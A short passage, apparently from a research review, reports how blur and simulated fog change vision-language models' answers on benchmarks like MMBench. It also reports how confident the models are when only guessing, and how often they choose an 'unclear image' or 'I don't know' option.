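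Accuracy can also hide changes in individual answers. Saxena and colleagues found that the mildest glass blur made 8% to 14% of their models' correct MMBench answers wrong, but also made some wrong answers right. Sui and colleagues found that mild corruption sometimes raised accuracy while making the models' confidence a worse guide to whether they were right.

Confidence is particularly misleading in dense fog. At a visibility of 1.95 metres, four of Fauzan and Surya's five models gave their chosen answers an average probability of 68% to 84%, although those answers were only guesses. Adding an answer option for images that were too unclear helped much more. At 7.8 metres, these four models chose it for 85% to 97% of the questions. When the option was worded "I don't know" instead, Qwen3-VL-2B chose it only 53% of the time.
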